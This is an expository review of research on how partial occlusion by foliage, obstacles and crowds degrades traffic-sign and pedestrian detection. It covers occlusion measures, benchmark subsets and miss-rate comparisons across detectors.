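Gimaletdinova and colleagues conclude that training sets must include real covered signs. This is plausible, because a network can learn to ignore plain squares without learning to ignore leaves. But the range of 55% to 82% includes the 64% that YOLO11x scored without any pasted shapes, and they do not report which model got which score, so the shapes may have helped one model considerably. They also accept that better simulation might work, and suggest mixing real photographs with artificial ones that have realistic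 textures.

### Why the hidden part matters

The exact occlusion level in a street photograph is rarely known. Noe, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, controlled the level by editing pictures of 30 UK signs. They covered each sign with a plain opaque rectangle that left 80%, 70%, 50%, 30%, 20% or 10% of it visible, and also kept the uncovered original. They placed the rectangle at a random position in one version and extended it upwards from the bottom edge in the other.

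They tested four vision-language systems, which take an image and answer in words. All four used the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4o from 2024, with different instructions. One only described the sign, two reasoned in steps, and one passed the task through three specialised roles. Each system saw every picture three times, which gave 4,680 answers.

The study was mainly about how to grade such answers and does not report a plain accuracy for each visibility level. The nearest equivalent is the share of answers that scored above 7 out of 10 against a written description of the sign. GPT-4o also did the grading. A second, stricter check was whether the answer meant the same as the description. The percentages in the table are calculated from the published counts and combine both kinds of covering and all four systems.

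| Visible share of the sign | Answers | Scored above 7 | Scored above 7 and passed the strict check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 360 | 60% | 47% |
| 80% | 720 | 44% | 30% |
| 70% | 720 | 39% | 28% |
| 50% | 720 | 28% | 21% |
| 30% | 720 | 8% | 3% |
| 20% | 720 | 9% | 4% |
| 10% | 720 | 5% | 2% |

The true accuracy probably lies between the figures in the last two columns. One of the researchers graded 49 answers by hand and accepted 17 that had failed the strict check, so the strict check undercounts correct answers. The lenient score overstates accuracy when little of the sign is visible. With 30% or less showing, more than half of the answers that scored above 7 failed the strict check, compared with 22% for uncovered signs.

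Only 60% of answers were good even when the signs were uncovered, partly because the system with three roles did badly throughout. Newer models may well do better, but the rate of decline is more interesting. Hiding 20% of the sign removed about a quarter of the good answers, and hiding half of it removed more than half of them. Estimates of which way an object faces, described earlier, barely changed until much more of the object was covered. Covering may affect signs more because so much of their meaning depends on a small symbol or a few digits.

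The position of the covering also matters. Noe's team gives the example of a no-stopping sign with the hours 8–20 in its upper part. A rectangle rising from the bottom leaves the hours readable until only about 30% of the sign is visible, while a randomly placed rectangle can hide them much sooner. Across all the signs, scores fell gradually when the rectangle rose from the bottom, and more steeply with the randomly placed rectangle as visibility dropped from 100% to 50%.

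A large random block also hides the centre of the picture more often than the edges, so Noe and colleagues cannot be right that it can hide any part with equal probability. To hide exactly half of a square picture, a rectangle must lie wholly inside it, and each of its sides must be at least half as long as the picture's. It therefore covers the centre wherever it lands. If the block is itself square, its sides are 71% as long as the picture's, and it always hides the middle 41% of the width and height, which is where most signs have their symbol. A covering of the same area from below leaves the whole upper half clear.

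On a speed limit sign, a few leaves over the first digit could hide everything that distinguishes 30 from 50, while a bush over the bottom of the red ring might hide none of it. Covering 10% of a sign can therefore hinder recognition more than covering 25%. A stop sign is easier to recognise when partly covered because its outline is distinctive.

Neither kind of rectangle closely resembles a branch, which often hangs from above or reaches in from the side and leaves gaps. A branch from above would hide the hours on the no-stopping sign first, the reverse of the bottom-up test. The experiment is good evidence that position matters, but its percentages may not apply to foliage.

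### Leaving covered signs out of the score

Large tests of sign recognition often don't measure performance on occluded signs separately. Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, assembled more than a million images of 454 types of sign, and they list occlusion among the practical problems. But none of their four special tests isolates covered signs, and the one for unclear signs consists of pictures smaller than 30 by 30 pixels. A model could therefore score well on the whole benchmark and still fail to recognise signs partly covered by branches.

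*Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (Lazar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to exclude partly covered signs from an evaluation. The team works at Qualcomm, which develops chips and driving systems. Its system uses a camera and lidar to find signs up to 200 m away, tracks them from image to image, and gives each sign several labels. One label, the occlusion attribute, records whether about 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the sign is hidden.

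Their reason is that an evaluation should separate software errors from cases in which nothing could have detected the sign. If an obstacle hides the features that define a sign, they argue, a miss shows only that the view was blocked, not that the detector performed badly. This is fair for a completely hidden sign, and the ambulance run in the NIST tests shows how confusing the results become without this distinction. But people can often still recognise a sign that is 50% or 75% hidden, and a better detector could improve results on these signs.

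Suppose a car passes 1,000 signs, of which 950 are clear and 50 are badly covered, and misses 10 of the clear ones and 30 of the covered ones. Its miss rate is 4%. Excluding the covered signs lowers the rate to about 1%, although the car is no better at detecting signs. The lower figure describes clear signs fairly well, but it leaves out the car's 60% miss rate on covered ones.

Qualcomm reports a headline miss rate of 0.49% over more than 2,500 hours of driving in more than 60 countries. It is unclear whether the filter affected this number. The paper describes the filter as part of the detection benchmark when it explains the occlusion attribute, but its results section states that the team evaluated all objects without filtering. The paper also gives no miss rate for each occlusion level, so the 0.49% is weak evidence of how well the system detects covered signs.

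The same paper reports a much weaker result on a selection of difficult drives with frequent occlusion, rapid changes of viewpoint and varied traffic. The detector alone found 73% of the signs, and tracking raised this only to 74%. The harder selection must explain part of the gap between this 26% miss rate and the 0.49% in the other test. The 0.49% test may also count a sign as found once the system has reported it anywhere along the drive, so that a few good images are enough, whereas the tracking test seems to compare boxes image by image. The paper does not explain the counting clearly.

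#### Errors in the occlusion label

The filter also depends on a classifier that makes mistakes. The best version correctly labelled 74% of uncovered signs but only 36% of those that were 75% hidden. Of the signs it labelled as completely hidden, 42% belonged in another group. Many of these errors are probably between neighbouring levels of occlusion, which even people find hard to tell apart. Even so, a filter with a cut-off at 75% would wrongly remove some signs and wrongly keep others.

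When the team tested only whether a sign was covered at all, the classifier detected 92% of the covered signs, and 93% of the signs it flagged were covered. The second figure would be lower on a road, because the published numbers imply that covered signs outnumbered uncovered ones by more than three to one in this test. If only one sign in ten were covered, the same classifier would flag 9 covered signs and 23 clear ones in every 100, so a filter that removed every flagged sign would discard mostly clear ones.

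Publishing the miss rate for each level of the attribute, with people checking the labels on a sample, would be a better use of it than leaving signs out. Qualcomm has enough data to do this, and the resulting table would be one of the most informative in the field.

In the car, the labels also let the planning software ignore signs it cannot use, including those the system classifies as unreadable because something partly covers them. This makes sense for a parking notice, but it could be the wrong response to a possible stop sign, since a red octagon behind a hedge is a reason to slow down even if the word is illegible.

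### Finding overgrown signs before a car needs them

Road authorities can uncover a sign by trimming a hedge, without retraining any detector, but inspectors normally have to look for covered signs themselves. Several groups have tried to automate this search with laser scanners (lidar) on vehicles. A scan produces a three-dimensional model of the road, from which a computer can work out what any driver would see. Huang and colleagues (2017) point out in *Traffic sign occlusion detection using mobile laser scanning point cloud* that lidar also has an advantage over a camera, because some laser pulses pass through small gaps between leaves, allowing the scanner to measure a sign behind foliage.

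Hirt, Holtkamp and colleagues (2022), in *Occlusion detection of traffic signs by voxel-based ray tracing*, calculated how visible traffic signs were to road users on a street in Munich. They took the positions of signs and traffic lights from a digital city model and the trees from a laser scan. They divided the space into 10 cm cubes, marked each cube as empty, occupied or unmeasured, and drew lines from a road user's eyes to points across the face of the sign. The share of lines that reach the sign is its visibility from that position, and the cubes that block the other lines show where someone needs to prune.

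In one case, branches partly hid a traffic light from an approaching driver, but the light was visible near the junction. Its visibility averaged 61% along the driver's whole path. A yes-or-no warning was much less useful, because it reported a conflict in all ten published cases. One of those reports was probably false, since a single cube seems to have been assigned to an obstacle that did not reach that far in the camera image.

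The results also depend on the size of the cubes. A pedestrian light had an average visibility of 13% with 10 cm cubes and 91% with 20 cm cubes. Reducing the cubes to 7.5 cm changed the averages by at most seven percentage points, which gives some confidence in the finer grids, but Hirt's team had no independent measurement of the space to show which was right. Unmeasured cubes also caused problems, especially for a cyclist on a low recumbent bike, whose view passed through parked cars that the laser had not fully scanned.

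#### Measuring visibility along the whole road

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Visibility Field Evaluation of Traffic Sign*, calculated visibility over the whole road surface instead of along a single path. They placed viewpoints in several parallel lines 1.2 m above the road and worked out how large the sign and the obstacle would appear from each. To check the results, they took 144 photographs along a road in Xiamen, China, and outlined the signs and obstacles by hand. Their calculations of how much of the sign was hidden were about 95% accurate.

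Their visibility score also takes account of where the obstacle is. Let $r$ be the hidden share, $d$ the distance from the centre of the covered area to the centre of the sign, and $d_{\max}$ its maximum. The score $V$ for the effect of the obstacle is

$$V = e^{-\lambda E}, \qquad E = \alpha r + (1-\alpha)\left(1-\frac{d}{d_{\max}}\right)r$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much weight goes to area alone and $\lambda$ is at least 6. With $\alpha$ = 0.5 and $\lambda$ = 6, an obstacle that hides 30% of the sign right at the centre gives a score of 0.17. If the same area is hidden near the edge, with $d$ at 80% of its maximum, the score is 0.34. A second factor then lowers the score for signs that look small or stand at an angle.

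This agrees in direction with the test on UK signs, but the formula is an assumption about human sight. The researchers set $\lambda$ so that a half-covered sign would count as practically unrecognisable, rather than fitting it to the behaviour of people or detectors. The hidden share itself, calculated for every position on the road, is more dependable. Combined with a detector's measured miss rate at each occlusion level, it could predict where on the approach a car would first recognise the sign.

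#### One overgrown sign on a motorway

In *Comparative Analysis of Morphological (MCSS) and Learning-Based (SPG) Strategies*, Pascucci, Shin and colleagues (2023) applied a similar method to a sign behind summer vegetation on Interstate 65 in Indiana. They treated a sign as clearly visible if plants covered less than 10% of it. The sign became visible at 30 m in data from one scanning vehicle and at 50 m in data from another. Under US guidance, a sign should be visible from at least 91 m at 60 mph (97 km/h), even if it is not critical. At that speed, a driver reaches the sign in 3.4 seconds from 91 m and in 1.1 seconds from 30 m.

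Scans from both vehicles showed that the sign needed attention, but their results differed by 20 m, which is a large gap. The vehicle with the more precise lasers captured the plants less completely, and the researchers trust the other one more. The method also counts a 10 cm square of the sign as hidden if any vegetation point falls in front of it, so thin foliage could look more solid than it is. The comparison covered one sign on one day. The team's winter scan covered a different stretch of road, so the study did not measure how much visibility changes when the leaves fall, which matters for deciding when to inspect.

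#### Grading a sign's condition from pictures

A general sign inspection system from the University of Missouri also covers vegetation, among many other problems. In *A VLM-Enhanced Framework for Comprehensive Traffic Sign Condition Assessment*, Zhang, Owor and colleagues (2025) trained three vision-language models to describe a sign's legibility, colour, shape and surroundings, using five words for each. They used 1,353 images, including 300 of good signs that they had damaged artificially. The effects added to these training images included shadows of branches or poles, branches over the edge of the sign, heavy vegetation, and poles or other objects in front. The system does not report these effects as separate categories, but describes whether the sign is obstructed with words such as "unobstructed, clear, open".

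The best model's words for the signs' surroundings had an average similarity of 0.76 to those of human annotators, where 1 is a perfect match. This is a similarity score, not an accuracy of 76%. Most signs have clear surroundings, so a model that always answered "unobstructed" might also score fairly well. In one published example, the model described the text of a stop sign as partially obstructed and its surroundings as unobstructed.

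The system then combines the descriptions with a laser measurement of how well the sign reflects headlights to produce a condition score from 0 to 10. The sign's surroundings contribute at most one point. If the system detected a bush but still classed the text as legible, an otherwise perfect sign would score about 9 and pass as fit for continued use. In a trial on 462 signs in Columbia, Missouri, the system marked 68 for immediate replacement, all because of poor reflection rather than plants. Replacing an overgrown sign would not clear the plants, so a useful version would need a separate warning for vegetation.

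## Pedestrians from fully visible to 99% hidden: seven detectors compared

A partly covered pedestrian is in some ways easier to detect than a partly covered sign, because recognizing a person doesn't depend on reading a single digit, and a head and shoulders above a hedge still look like a person. Gilroy, Mullins and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Partial Occlusion on Pedestrian Detectability*, tested seven detectors on people at occlusion levels from 0 to 99%. In general, detections fell sharply only once more than half of the body was hidden. How reliable that threshold is depends on how occlusion is measured, and researchers have not agreed on a method.

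### What counts as heavy occlusion

Most pedestrian datasets use two or three occlusion categories, but the limits of those categories differ between datasets. *An Objective Method for Pedestrian Occlusion Level Classification* (Gilroy, Glavin and colleagues, 2022) collects many of the definitions. *Prediction of Occluded Pedestrians in Road Scenes using Human-like Reasoning* (2024) gives those of JAAD and PIE, two datasets about how pedestrians behave at crossings. The table applies the definitions to a pedestrian who is 38% hidden.

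| Dataset | Categories, by share hidden | Label for a pedestrian 38% hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Caltech Pedestrian | partial 1–35%, heavy 35–80% | heavy |
| CityPersons | reasonable up to 35%, heavy above 35% | heavy |
| SAIL-VOS | partial 1–25%, heavy 25–75% | heavy |
| Daimler Tsinghua | low under 10%, partial 10–40%, heavy 41–80% | partial |
| Multispectral Pedestrian | partial up to 50%, heavy above 50% | partial |
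| JAAD and PIE | partial 25–75%, full above 75% | partial |
| EuroCity Persons | low 10–40%, moderate 40–80%, strong above 80% | low |

Annotators of KITTI, a widely used set of driving images, labelled occlusion with descriptions such as "partly occluded" and "difficult to see" rather than percentages. A miss rate for "heavy occlusion" therefore means little without the name of the dataset. For CityPersons, the reader also needs to know the upper limit of the heavy category, because researchers use different ones.

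### Boxes, pixels and body surface

Two datasets can also disagree about the percentage itself. Zhang, Benenson and Schiele (2017), in *CityPersons*, marked about 35,000 people in 5,000 street images from 27 cities in Germany and neighbouring countries. For each pedestrian, an annotator drew a line from the top of the head to the midpoint between the feet, guessing where these were if something covered them. Software turned the line into a full-body box whose width is always 0.41 times its height. It also drew the tightest box around the visible pixels of the person. The occlusion level follows from the two areas:

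$$\text{hidden share} = 1 - \frac{\text{area of visible box}}{\text{area of full box}}$$

The ratio of the visible box to the full box is a tolerable measure of occlusion when a wall or a parked car covers one end or side of a person, but it fails for a thin pole. Suppose a walking pedestrian is 200 pixels tall, with a full box 82 pixels wide and arms and legs that reach both of its sides, and the body fills 8,000 of the box's 16,400 pixels. A pole 12 pixels wide, about 10 cm at the pedestrian's distance, runs down the middle and hides 2,000 pixels of the body, or 25%. Parts of the body still show on both sides of the pole, so the visible box keeps its full width and loses perhaps two rows at the top of the head. The hidden share calculated from the boxes is therefore only 1%.

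Gilroy's team wanted a measure that follows the visible body more closely. Their software first locates 17 points on the body, such as the shoulders, knees and ankles, and estimates whether each is visible. It then checks that each visible point lies inside an outline of the person drawn by Mask R-CNN, a version of Faster R-CNN that outputs outlines as well as boxes. Finally, it adds up the visible body parts using a rule that doctors use to estimate the extent of burns, adapted to flat images. The head counts for 9% of the body's surface, the upper and lower torso for 18% each, each arm for 9% and each leg for 18%, for a total of 99%.

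On 200 pictures with pasted obstacles, this method came closer to the share of hidden pixels than the CityPersons boxes did. For example, a knee-high bush covers a little over a quarter of a person's height, and so of the box, but only 18% of the body surface on this scale.

This method also fails for poles. The nose is the only one of the 17 points on the body's midline, and the head counts as visible if an eye or an ear shows, so the central pole in the example would give an occlusion level of 0%. If the same pole stood slightly to one side and covered a shoulder, hip, knee and ankle, the level would jump to 58.5%, because each half of the torso counts as visible only when both of its points are visible. Gilroy and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, which is that the software sometimes reports several people or misses a piece when an obstacle cuts a person into pieces. Of the three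 measures, only a pixel count gives a sensible result for poles.

The body-surface method also counts parts as hidden when the person's own body blocks them. Someone in profile, with the far shoulder and arm out of view, can be 27% hidden with nothing in front of them. This is useful for studying poses, but a low occlusion level on this scale doesn't necessarily involve an obstacle.

### Seven detectors and ten occlusion bands

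Gilroy and colleagues used the body-surface method to build a test set of 820 pedestrians in 724 images, and checked complex cases at very high occlusion by hand. Some of the obstacles were in the original photographs, and the team pasted others over fully visible people. The pedestrians fall into ten bands, from 0–9% to 90–99% hidden, with at least 55 in each. All seven detectors were trained on COCO, so none had special training on pedestrians or occlusion.

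The scores are mAP averaged over IoU requirements from 0.5 to 0.95, which rewards boxes that fit tightly.

| Detector | Type | Overall mAP | Behaviour under occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| CenterNet | predicts a centre point, then the box | 0.533 | best mAP up to 80% hidden |
| SSDlite | one-stage | 0.464 | many detections at high occlusion, very many false alarms |
| SSD | one-stage | 0.412 | the same |
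| Mask R-CNN | two-stage | 0.411 | best mAP above 80% hidden |
| R-FCN | two-stage | 0.411 | few false alarms |
| Faster R-CNN | two-stage | 0.398 | few false alarms |
| RetinaNet | one-stage | 0.361 | detections fall beyond 30% hidden |

For most of the detectors, the share of people found fell markedly once people were more than about 50% hidden. RetinaNet began to fail at about 30%, while SSD and SSDlite kept finding nearly as many people up to 60%. This slow decline followed by a steep one is closer to the earlier result for judging which way an object faces than to the result for UK signs.

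The 50% figure is approximate. With 55 people in a band, a measured detection rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, which is too large to tell whether the decline begins at 45% or 60%. The small differences between detectors in the middle of the table are not meaningful. Mask R-CNN's lead above 80% also calls for some caution, because the model was also used to help annotate the images.

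#### False alarms and low scores

SSD and SSDlite produced roughly 100 times as many false alarms as Faster R-CNN and R-FCN, and about 16 times as many as Mask R-CNN. The number of false alarms did not depend much on how much of the pedestrian was hidden, because most of them were unrelated to the pedestrian.

In one picture, Faster R-CNN returned four boxes, and the one correct box had a confidence score of 88%. SSD returned 84 boxes, and the one correct box had a score of 22% (20% in another passage of the paper). Both detectors found the pedestrian, but a car with a confidence threshold of 50% would discard SSD's correct box. If many of SSD's other correct boxes scored this low, its high detection rate at heavy occlusion would largely disappear at that threshold.

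Gilroy's team attributes the difference mainly to the design of one-stage detectors, but the evidence for this is weak. RetinaNet is also a one-stage detector, and it found the fewest people. SSD and SSDlite were also the only models the team took from the Torchvision software library; the other five came from a different collection. If the two sources discard low-scoring boxes at different thresholds, that alone could produce much of the gap. Comparing the detectors at the same number of false alarms per image would settle whether it does.

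#### Which obstacles, and which pedestrians

The benchmark mixes many kinds of obstacle and does not report results for each separately, so it cannot show whether a bush impairs detection more than a car door at the same occlusion level. Its occlusion levels are least reliable for poles. Many of the images come from collections made for recognising the same person in different photographs. These usually show one large figure, and the test set has only about 1.1 labelled people per image. Pedestrians on a real road are often smaller and further away, so detectors would probably begin to miss them at lower occlusion levels.

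Using pedestrians who appear large in the image does help researchers separate the effect of occlusion from that of distance. The team ran the same detectors on KITTI, where performance also fell from visible to partly occluded pedestrians, and again for those that were difficult to see. But people in KITTI's harder groups may also be small or badly lit. In *Occlusion for Free*, for example, the detector missed 27% of largely occluded KITTI pedestrians and 3% of visible ones, but the occluded pedestrians were also further away on average.

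The seven detectors are now old, so the results are best read as a baseline. Newer detectors may well start to fail only at higher levels of occlusion, but the benchmark doesn't show how much higher. *Replacing the human driver* (2023), a journal version of the study by Gilroy, Mullins and colleagues, also covers seven models.

#### Does the head matter most?

Gilroy and colleagues tested whether detectors rely mainly on the head, which would make the overall occlusion level matter less than whether a branch covered the face. They split the test set into 568 pedestrians with a visible head and 252 without, and ran Faster R-CNN, SSD and RetinaNet on each group. Performance declined as occlusion increased in both groups, and they concluded that the detectors were not biased towards the head.

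The result shows that other parts of the body matter, but it does not rule out that the head matters more. Testing that would require comparing people with and without a visible head in the same occlusion band, and the 252 people without one average only 25 per band, too few for a precise comparison. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025), a later study of pedestrian detectors, also reports that parts other than the head matter, since hiding any joint of the body significantly raised the miss rate.

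### Hidden by a hedge or hidden by a crowd

A pedestrian behind a hedge and a pedestrian behind another pedestrian can have the same occlusion level, but they cause different problems for the detector. When one pedestrian hides another, non-maximum suppression can also remove the correct box for the hidden person. Fewer than 30% of the people in CityPersons are fully visible, and its city centres are crowded, so a single occlusion score on that dataset mixes both problems.

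Feifel, Franke and colleagues, in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, a workshop paper of 2022 that reappeared online in November 2025, separated the two. They used existing labels that assign each pixel of the CityPersons images to a kind of object, and each pixel of a person to a particular individual. Within the full-body box of each pedestrian, they calculated three shares:

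$$\phi = \frac{\text{pixels of this person}}{\text{all pixels in the box}}, \qquad \phi_e = \frac{\text{pixels of possible obstacles}}{\text{all pixels in the box}}, \qquad \phi_c = \frac{\text{pixels of this person}}{\text{pixels of all people in the box}}$$

The possible obstacles are 20 kinds of object, including cars, traffic signs and vegetation. A pedestrian with $\phi$ below 0.6 counts as possibly occluded, and the other two shares indicate the cause.

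Suppose a box of 16,400 pixels contains 4,000 pixels of the pedestrian, 11,500 of a hedge and no other people. Then the overall visibility $\phi$ is 0.24, $\phi_e$ is 0.70 and $\phi_c$ is 1. If other people instead fill 6,000 pixels and there is no hedge, $\phi$ is still 0.24 but $\phi_c$ falls to 0.40. Readers can therefore use $\phi_e$ and $\phi_c$ to tell what is hiding the pedestrian.

The team counted 932 occluded pedestrians in the CityPersons validation images. The environment hid 364 of them (39%), other people hid 438 (47%), and a mixture of both hid 130 (14%). Another 1,617 pedestrians were clearly visible. The exact cut-offs between the groups are uncertain because the inequalities as printed would leave the first two groups empty, so the team must have used slightly different ones.

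The figure of 364 is also an upper limit for people hidden by street objects, since it includes people cut off by the edge of the image. It does not separate vegetation and signs from parked cars, which are probably the most common obstacle in a city street. The pixel labels do not record depth, so a hedge behind a pedestrian adds to $\phi_e$ just as a hedge in front does. Feifel and colleagues expect that depth measurements would improve the sorting.

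The researchers trained 44 detectors but report miss rates only for the clearly visible groups. The miss rate for the 364 people hidden by the environment would be the most relevant number for natural occlusion. The researchers have published their code, so someone could calculate this rate with little effort.

### The close pedestrian that the usual test leaves out

Most papers on pedestrian detection report their main result on the "reasonable" subset of CityPersons, which includes a person if the full-body box is at least 50 pixels tall and the visible box covers at least 65% of it. Distance matters only through its effect on height in pixels. Based on the figures in Feifel's paper, a person 1.7 m tall appears about 190 pixels tall at 22 m, and so about 50 pixels tall at 84 m. The subset therefore includes a clearly visible person 80 m away but excludes a person 10 m away whose lower 40%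 is behind a hedge, so a detector can miss the nearer person without affecting its score.

The fixed width of the full-body box can exclude people from the subset even when nothing blocks the view of them. A person 1.7 m tall gets a box 0.70 m wide. Someone standing side-on with arms down may be only 0.35 m wide, so the visible box covers half of the full one and the person counts as 50% hidden. This may be one reason the subset leaves out a pedestrian directly in front of the car in an example published by Feifel's team. The fixed width may also make CityPersons look somewhat more occluded than it is.

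Feifel and colleagues defined a foreground to put more weight on people close to the car. They calculated that a car at 30 km/h needs 22 m to stop, assuming a friction coefficient of only 0.3, a processing time of 0.4 seconds and 6 m of added distances. The foreground contains the 348 clearly visible people who are at least 190 pixels tall. The other 1,269 clearly visible people are the background.

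The score for each group is the log-average miss rate, the standard measure for this task. Researchers measure the miss rate at nine confidence thresholds, chosen to produce set numbers of false alarms per image from 0.01 to 1, and take the geometric mean. Averaged over repeated training runs, the four designs in the study scored 3.8% to 5.2% in the foreground, 9.0% to 12.4% in the background, and 9.1% to 11.6% on the reasonable subset. The score on the reasonable subset, which is the one usually reported, thus mainly reflects how well a detector finds distant people.

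With a very low confidence threshold of 0.01, 37 of the 44 detectors found everyone in the foreground, and the other seven each missed one person (0.29%). But the thresholds needed to find these pedestrians also produced false alarms. Even the detector with the fewest reported an average of 0.48 pedestrians per image in places unconnected to any real one.

But the foreground also leaves out occluded people. A pedestrian half hidden by a bush 10 m away belongs to neither the reasonable subset nor the foreground, although a late detection is most dangerous for that person. A third group, for close pedestrians behind obstacles, would be simple to add to Feifel's groups.

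### Miss rates on CityPersons since 2019

Feifel's comparison of heavy-occlusion miss rates ends in 2022, when its best detector scored 32.6%. Huang, Chiu and Su (2025) give more recent figures in *Pedestrian Detection based on Visible Guided Occlusion Handling*, including those of their own detector, VGPD. All values in the table are log-average miss rates, so lower is better.

| Detector | Year | Reasonable | Heavy |
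|---|---|---|---|
| CSP | 2019 | 11.0% | 39.4% or 49.3% |
| PRNet | 2020 | 10.8% | 42.0% or 53.3% |
| F2DNet | 2022 | 8.7% | 32.6% |
| LSFM | 2023 | 8.5% | 31.9% |
| MTOM | 2024 | 8.3% | 27.1% |
| VGPD | 2025 | 7.7% | 32.0% |

CSP and PRNet each have two published results for heavy occlusion, probably because the category's upper limit varies. *Generalizable Pedestrian Detection* (Hasan, Liao and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes a version that stops at 80% hidden from one that continues to 100%. CSP's miss rate of 39.4% is for the first, easier version. Adding people who are more than 80% hidden apparently raises the miss rate by about ten percentage points. Some comparisons mix the two versions in one column. Huang's team, for example, lists the higher figure for CSP and the lower one for PRNet, and does not state the limit for VGPD, so part of any apparent progress could come from an easier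 test.

If the recent detectors used the easier version, the heavy-occlusion score has improved by about 31% since 2019, from 39.4% to 27.1%, and the reasonable score by about 30%. In that case, detection has improved about as much for occluded pedestrians as for visible ones, and the relative gap has hardly narrowed. Even MTOM's heavy-occlusion score is more than three times its score on the reasonable subset. These figures combine pedestrians hidden by crowds, hedges, cars and poles, so they don't give the miss rate for pedestrians hidden by roadside objects alone.

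VGPD addresses occlusion during training. Extra parts of the network learn to draw a box around only the visible portion of each person, which teaches the shared layers to tell the person from the obstacle. These parts are removed before use, so they don't slow detection on the road. For heavily hidden people, the training also uses the visible box to decide which predictions to reward. Setting the limit for "heavily hidden" involves a compromise. On Caltech, using visible boxes only for people at most 20% visible gave a heavy-occlusion score of 25.4% and a reasonable score of 4.5%. Raising the limit to 40% worsened the first to 27.7% and improved the second to 3.4%.

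Training on pictures full of overlapping people does not seem to make a detector better at finding occluded pedestrians. Hasan and colleagues trained a detector called Cascade R-CNN on CrowdHuman, a collection of web pictures with about 23 people each, and tested it on CityPersons. Compared with training on CityPersons itself, its heavy-occlusion score worsened from 37.0% to 49.8%, and its reasonable score worsened by almost the same proportion, from 11.2% to 15.1%. The unfamiliar streets seem to have hurt detection in general.

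Small detectors that could run on cheap hardware do much worse when the test includes every pedestrian. In *DensePed-Lite* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), eleven such models, including the smallest YOLO26, found only 50% to 53% of the pedestrians in CityPersons. The study does not break this result down by occlusion level. It also shrank the images from 2,048 pixels wide to 640 by 640. This reduces a person 50 pixels tall to about 16 pixels, so many of the misses may be due to size rather than occlusion.

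## Which half of the body is hidden: effects on detection confidence

A low hedge and an overhanging branch can each hide half of a pedestrian, but the hedge leaves the head and shoulders visible and the branch leaves the legs. A detector therefore has quite different evidence at the same occlusion level. Experiments that covered one half at a time found that hiding the upper half harms detection more, but a much larger study of street images found that miss rates rise most when the legs are hidden. The conflict probably comes from the street study's criterion for counting a body part as hidden.

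### Three networks and two pasted obstacles

Henriksson, Berger and Ursing (2021), in *Understanding the Impact of Edge Cases from Occluded Pedestrians for ML Systems*, trained three copies of a small YOLO network on KITTI street images. One learned to detect whole pedestrians from the usual boxes. For the other two, they cut every pedestrian's box at mid-height, so one learned to detect upper bodies and the other lower bodies.

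A program then pasted a cardboard box over each pedestrian's upper body in the test images, as if the person were carrying it, or a brick wall over everything below the waist. The team also tested greyscale images, with and without the box. The table gives the mAP for pedestrians and the average confidence score. "Lost" is the share of the 314 images with pedestrians in which the whole-body network's score fell by more than 0.5 or the network returned no detection.

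| Test images | mAP: whole / upper / lower network | Confidence: whole / upper / lower network | Lost by whole-body network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.874 / 0.852 / 0.845 | 0.844 / 0.803 / 0.801 | – |
| Box over upper body | 0.791 / 0.584 / 0.787 | 0.704 / 0.532 / 0.766 | 8.3% |
| Wall over lower body | 0.817 / 0.823 / 0.638 | 0.810 / 0.764 / 0.654 | 1.0% |
| Greyscale | 0.814 / 0.796 / 0.795 | 0.816 / 0.770 / 0.785 | 14.3% |
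| Greyscale with box | 0.784 / 0.768 / 0.796 | 0.698 / 0.403 / 0.779 | 26.8% |

The upper-body network's mAP of 0.768 in the last row is probably a mistake, because removing colour is unlikely to have raised mAP from 0.584 while the network's confidence fell.

The box lowered the whole-body network's average confidence by 0.140, while the wall lowered it by only 0.034. The network lost detections in 26 images with the box and in 3 with the wall. Henriksson and colleagues conclude that the upper body is considerably more important for detection. That seems right for this network, but the two obstacles also differ in shape and texture. Street images used for training probably show many people standing behind parked cars and few with a box in front of their face, so the box may have reduced detection further because it was unfamiliar.

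The two obstacles differ much less in mAP, which was 0.791 with the box and 0.817 with the wall, because mAP depends on the order of the scores, not their level. If every correct detection dropped from 0.9 to 0.6 while all false alarms stayed below 0.6, mAP would not change, but a car with a confidence threshold of 0.7 would miss all of those pedestrians.

#### What the averages leave out

Average confidence can also be misleading. Adding greyscale to the box lowered the whole-body network's average only from 0.704 to 0.698, but raised the number of lost images from 26 to 84. Greyscale alone caused 45 lost images, yet the average was still 0.816.

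These figures are hard to reconcile if a missing detection counts as a score of zero. A fall of more than 0.5 in 14.3% of images would alone lower the average by at least 0.07, but the paper reports an average reduction of 0.05. Either the scores rose in many other images or, more likely, the averages leave out images with no detection. If all 45 lost images had no detection and counted as zero, the greyscale average would be 0.70 instead of 0.82. *Occlusion for Free* also warns that results based only on detected pedestrians are biased towards the easier cases.

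The paper also plots one score per image and does not explain how it treated images with several people, so the results might omit a missed pedestrian next to a detected one.

The networks lost more detections with greyscale than with the box, but this is weak evidence about occlusion. None of them had trained on greyscale images, so the test mostly measures how they respond to unfamiliar images.

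### Why the lower-body network stays confident

With the box in place, the lower-body network had an average confidence of 0.766, against 0.704 for the whole-body network, and it had the higher score in 60% of the images. This difference is mostly due to the labels. The whole-body network was trained to detect a head, shoulders and legs together, and the box hides half of these features. The legs are still in full view, and they are all that the lower-body network was trained to detect.

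The network's confidence fell slightly, from 0.801, even though the box lay outside the area it had learned to mark. Henriksson's team found this surprising. The confidence probably fell because the network had also learned that legs usually have a torso above them.

The lower-body network's mAP with the box was 0.787, practically the same as the whole-body network's 0.791, so its higher confidence scores do not mean that it found more people. The two networks' scores may also not be on the same scale, since nobody calibrated them.

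#### What a combination could gain

Henriksson and colleagues propose a cascade in which the upper- and lower-body networks support the whole-body network when its confidence is low. They did not build or test it. It could help when an obstacle covers the face and shoulders, because the lower-body network might push a doubtful detection above the threshold. A large difference between the upper- and lower-body scores would also suggest that something is covering part of the person.

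The upper-body network helps less with a low hedge. With the wall in place, it scored higher than the whole-body network in only 19.7% of the images, and the two networks' mAPs were nearly equal.

Running the extra networks only when the whole-body network has low confidence would save computing time, but this cascade would not start in the worst cases, where the whole-body network returns nothing and there is no low score to trigger it. To cover those cases, the car would have to run all three networks on every image, or start the cascade from weak candidate boxes that it normally discards. Each extra network also adds false alarms.

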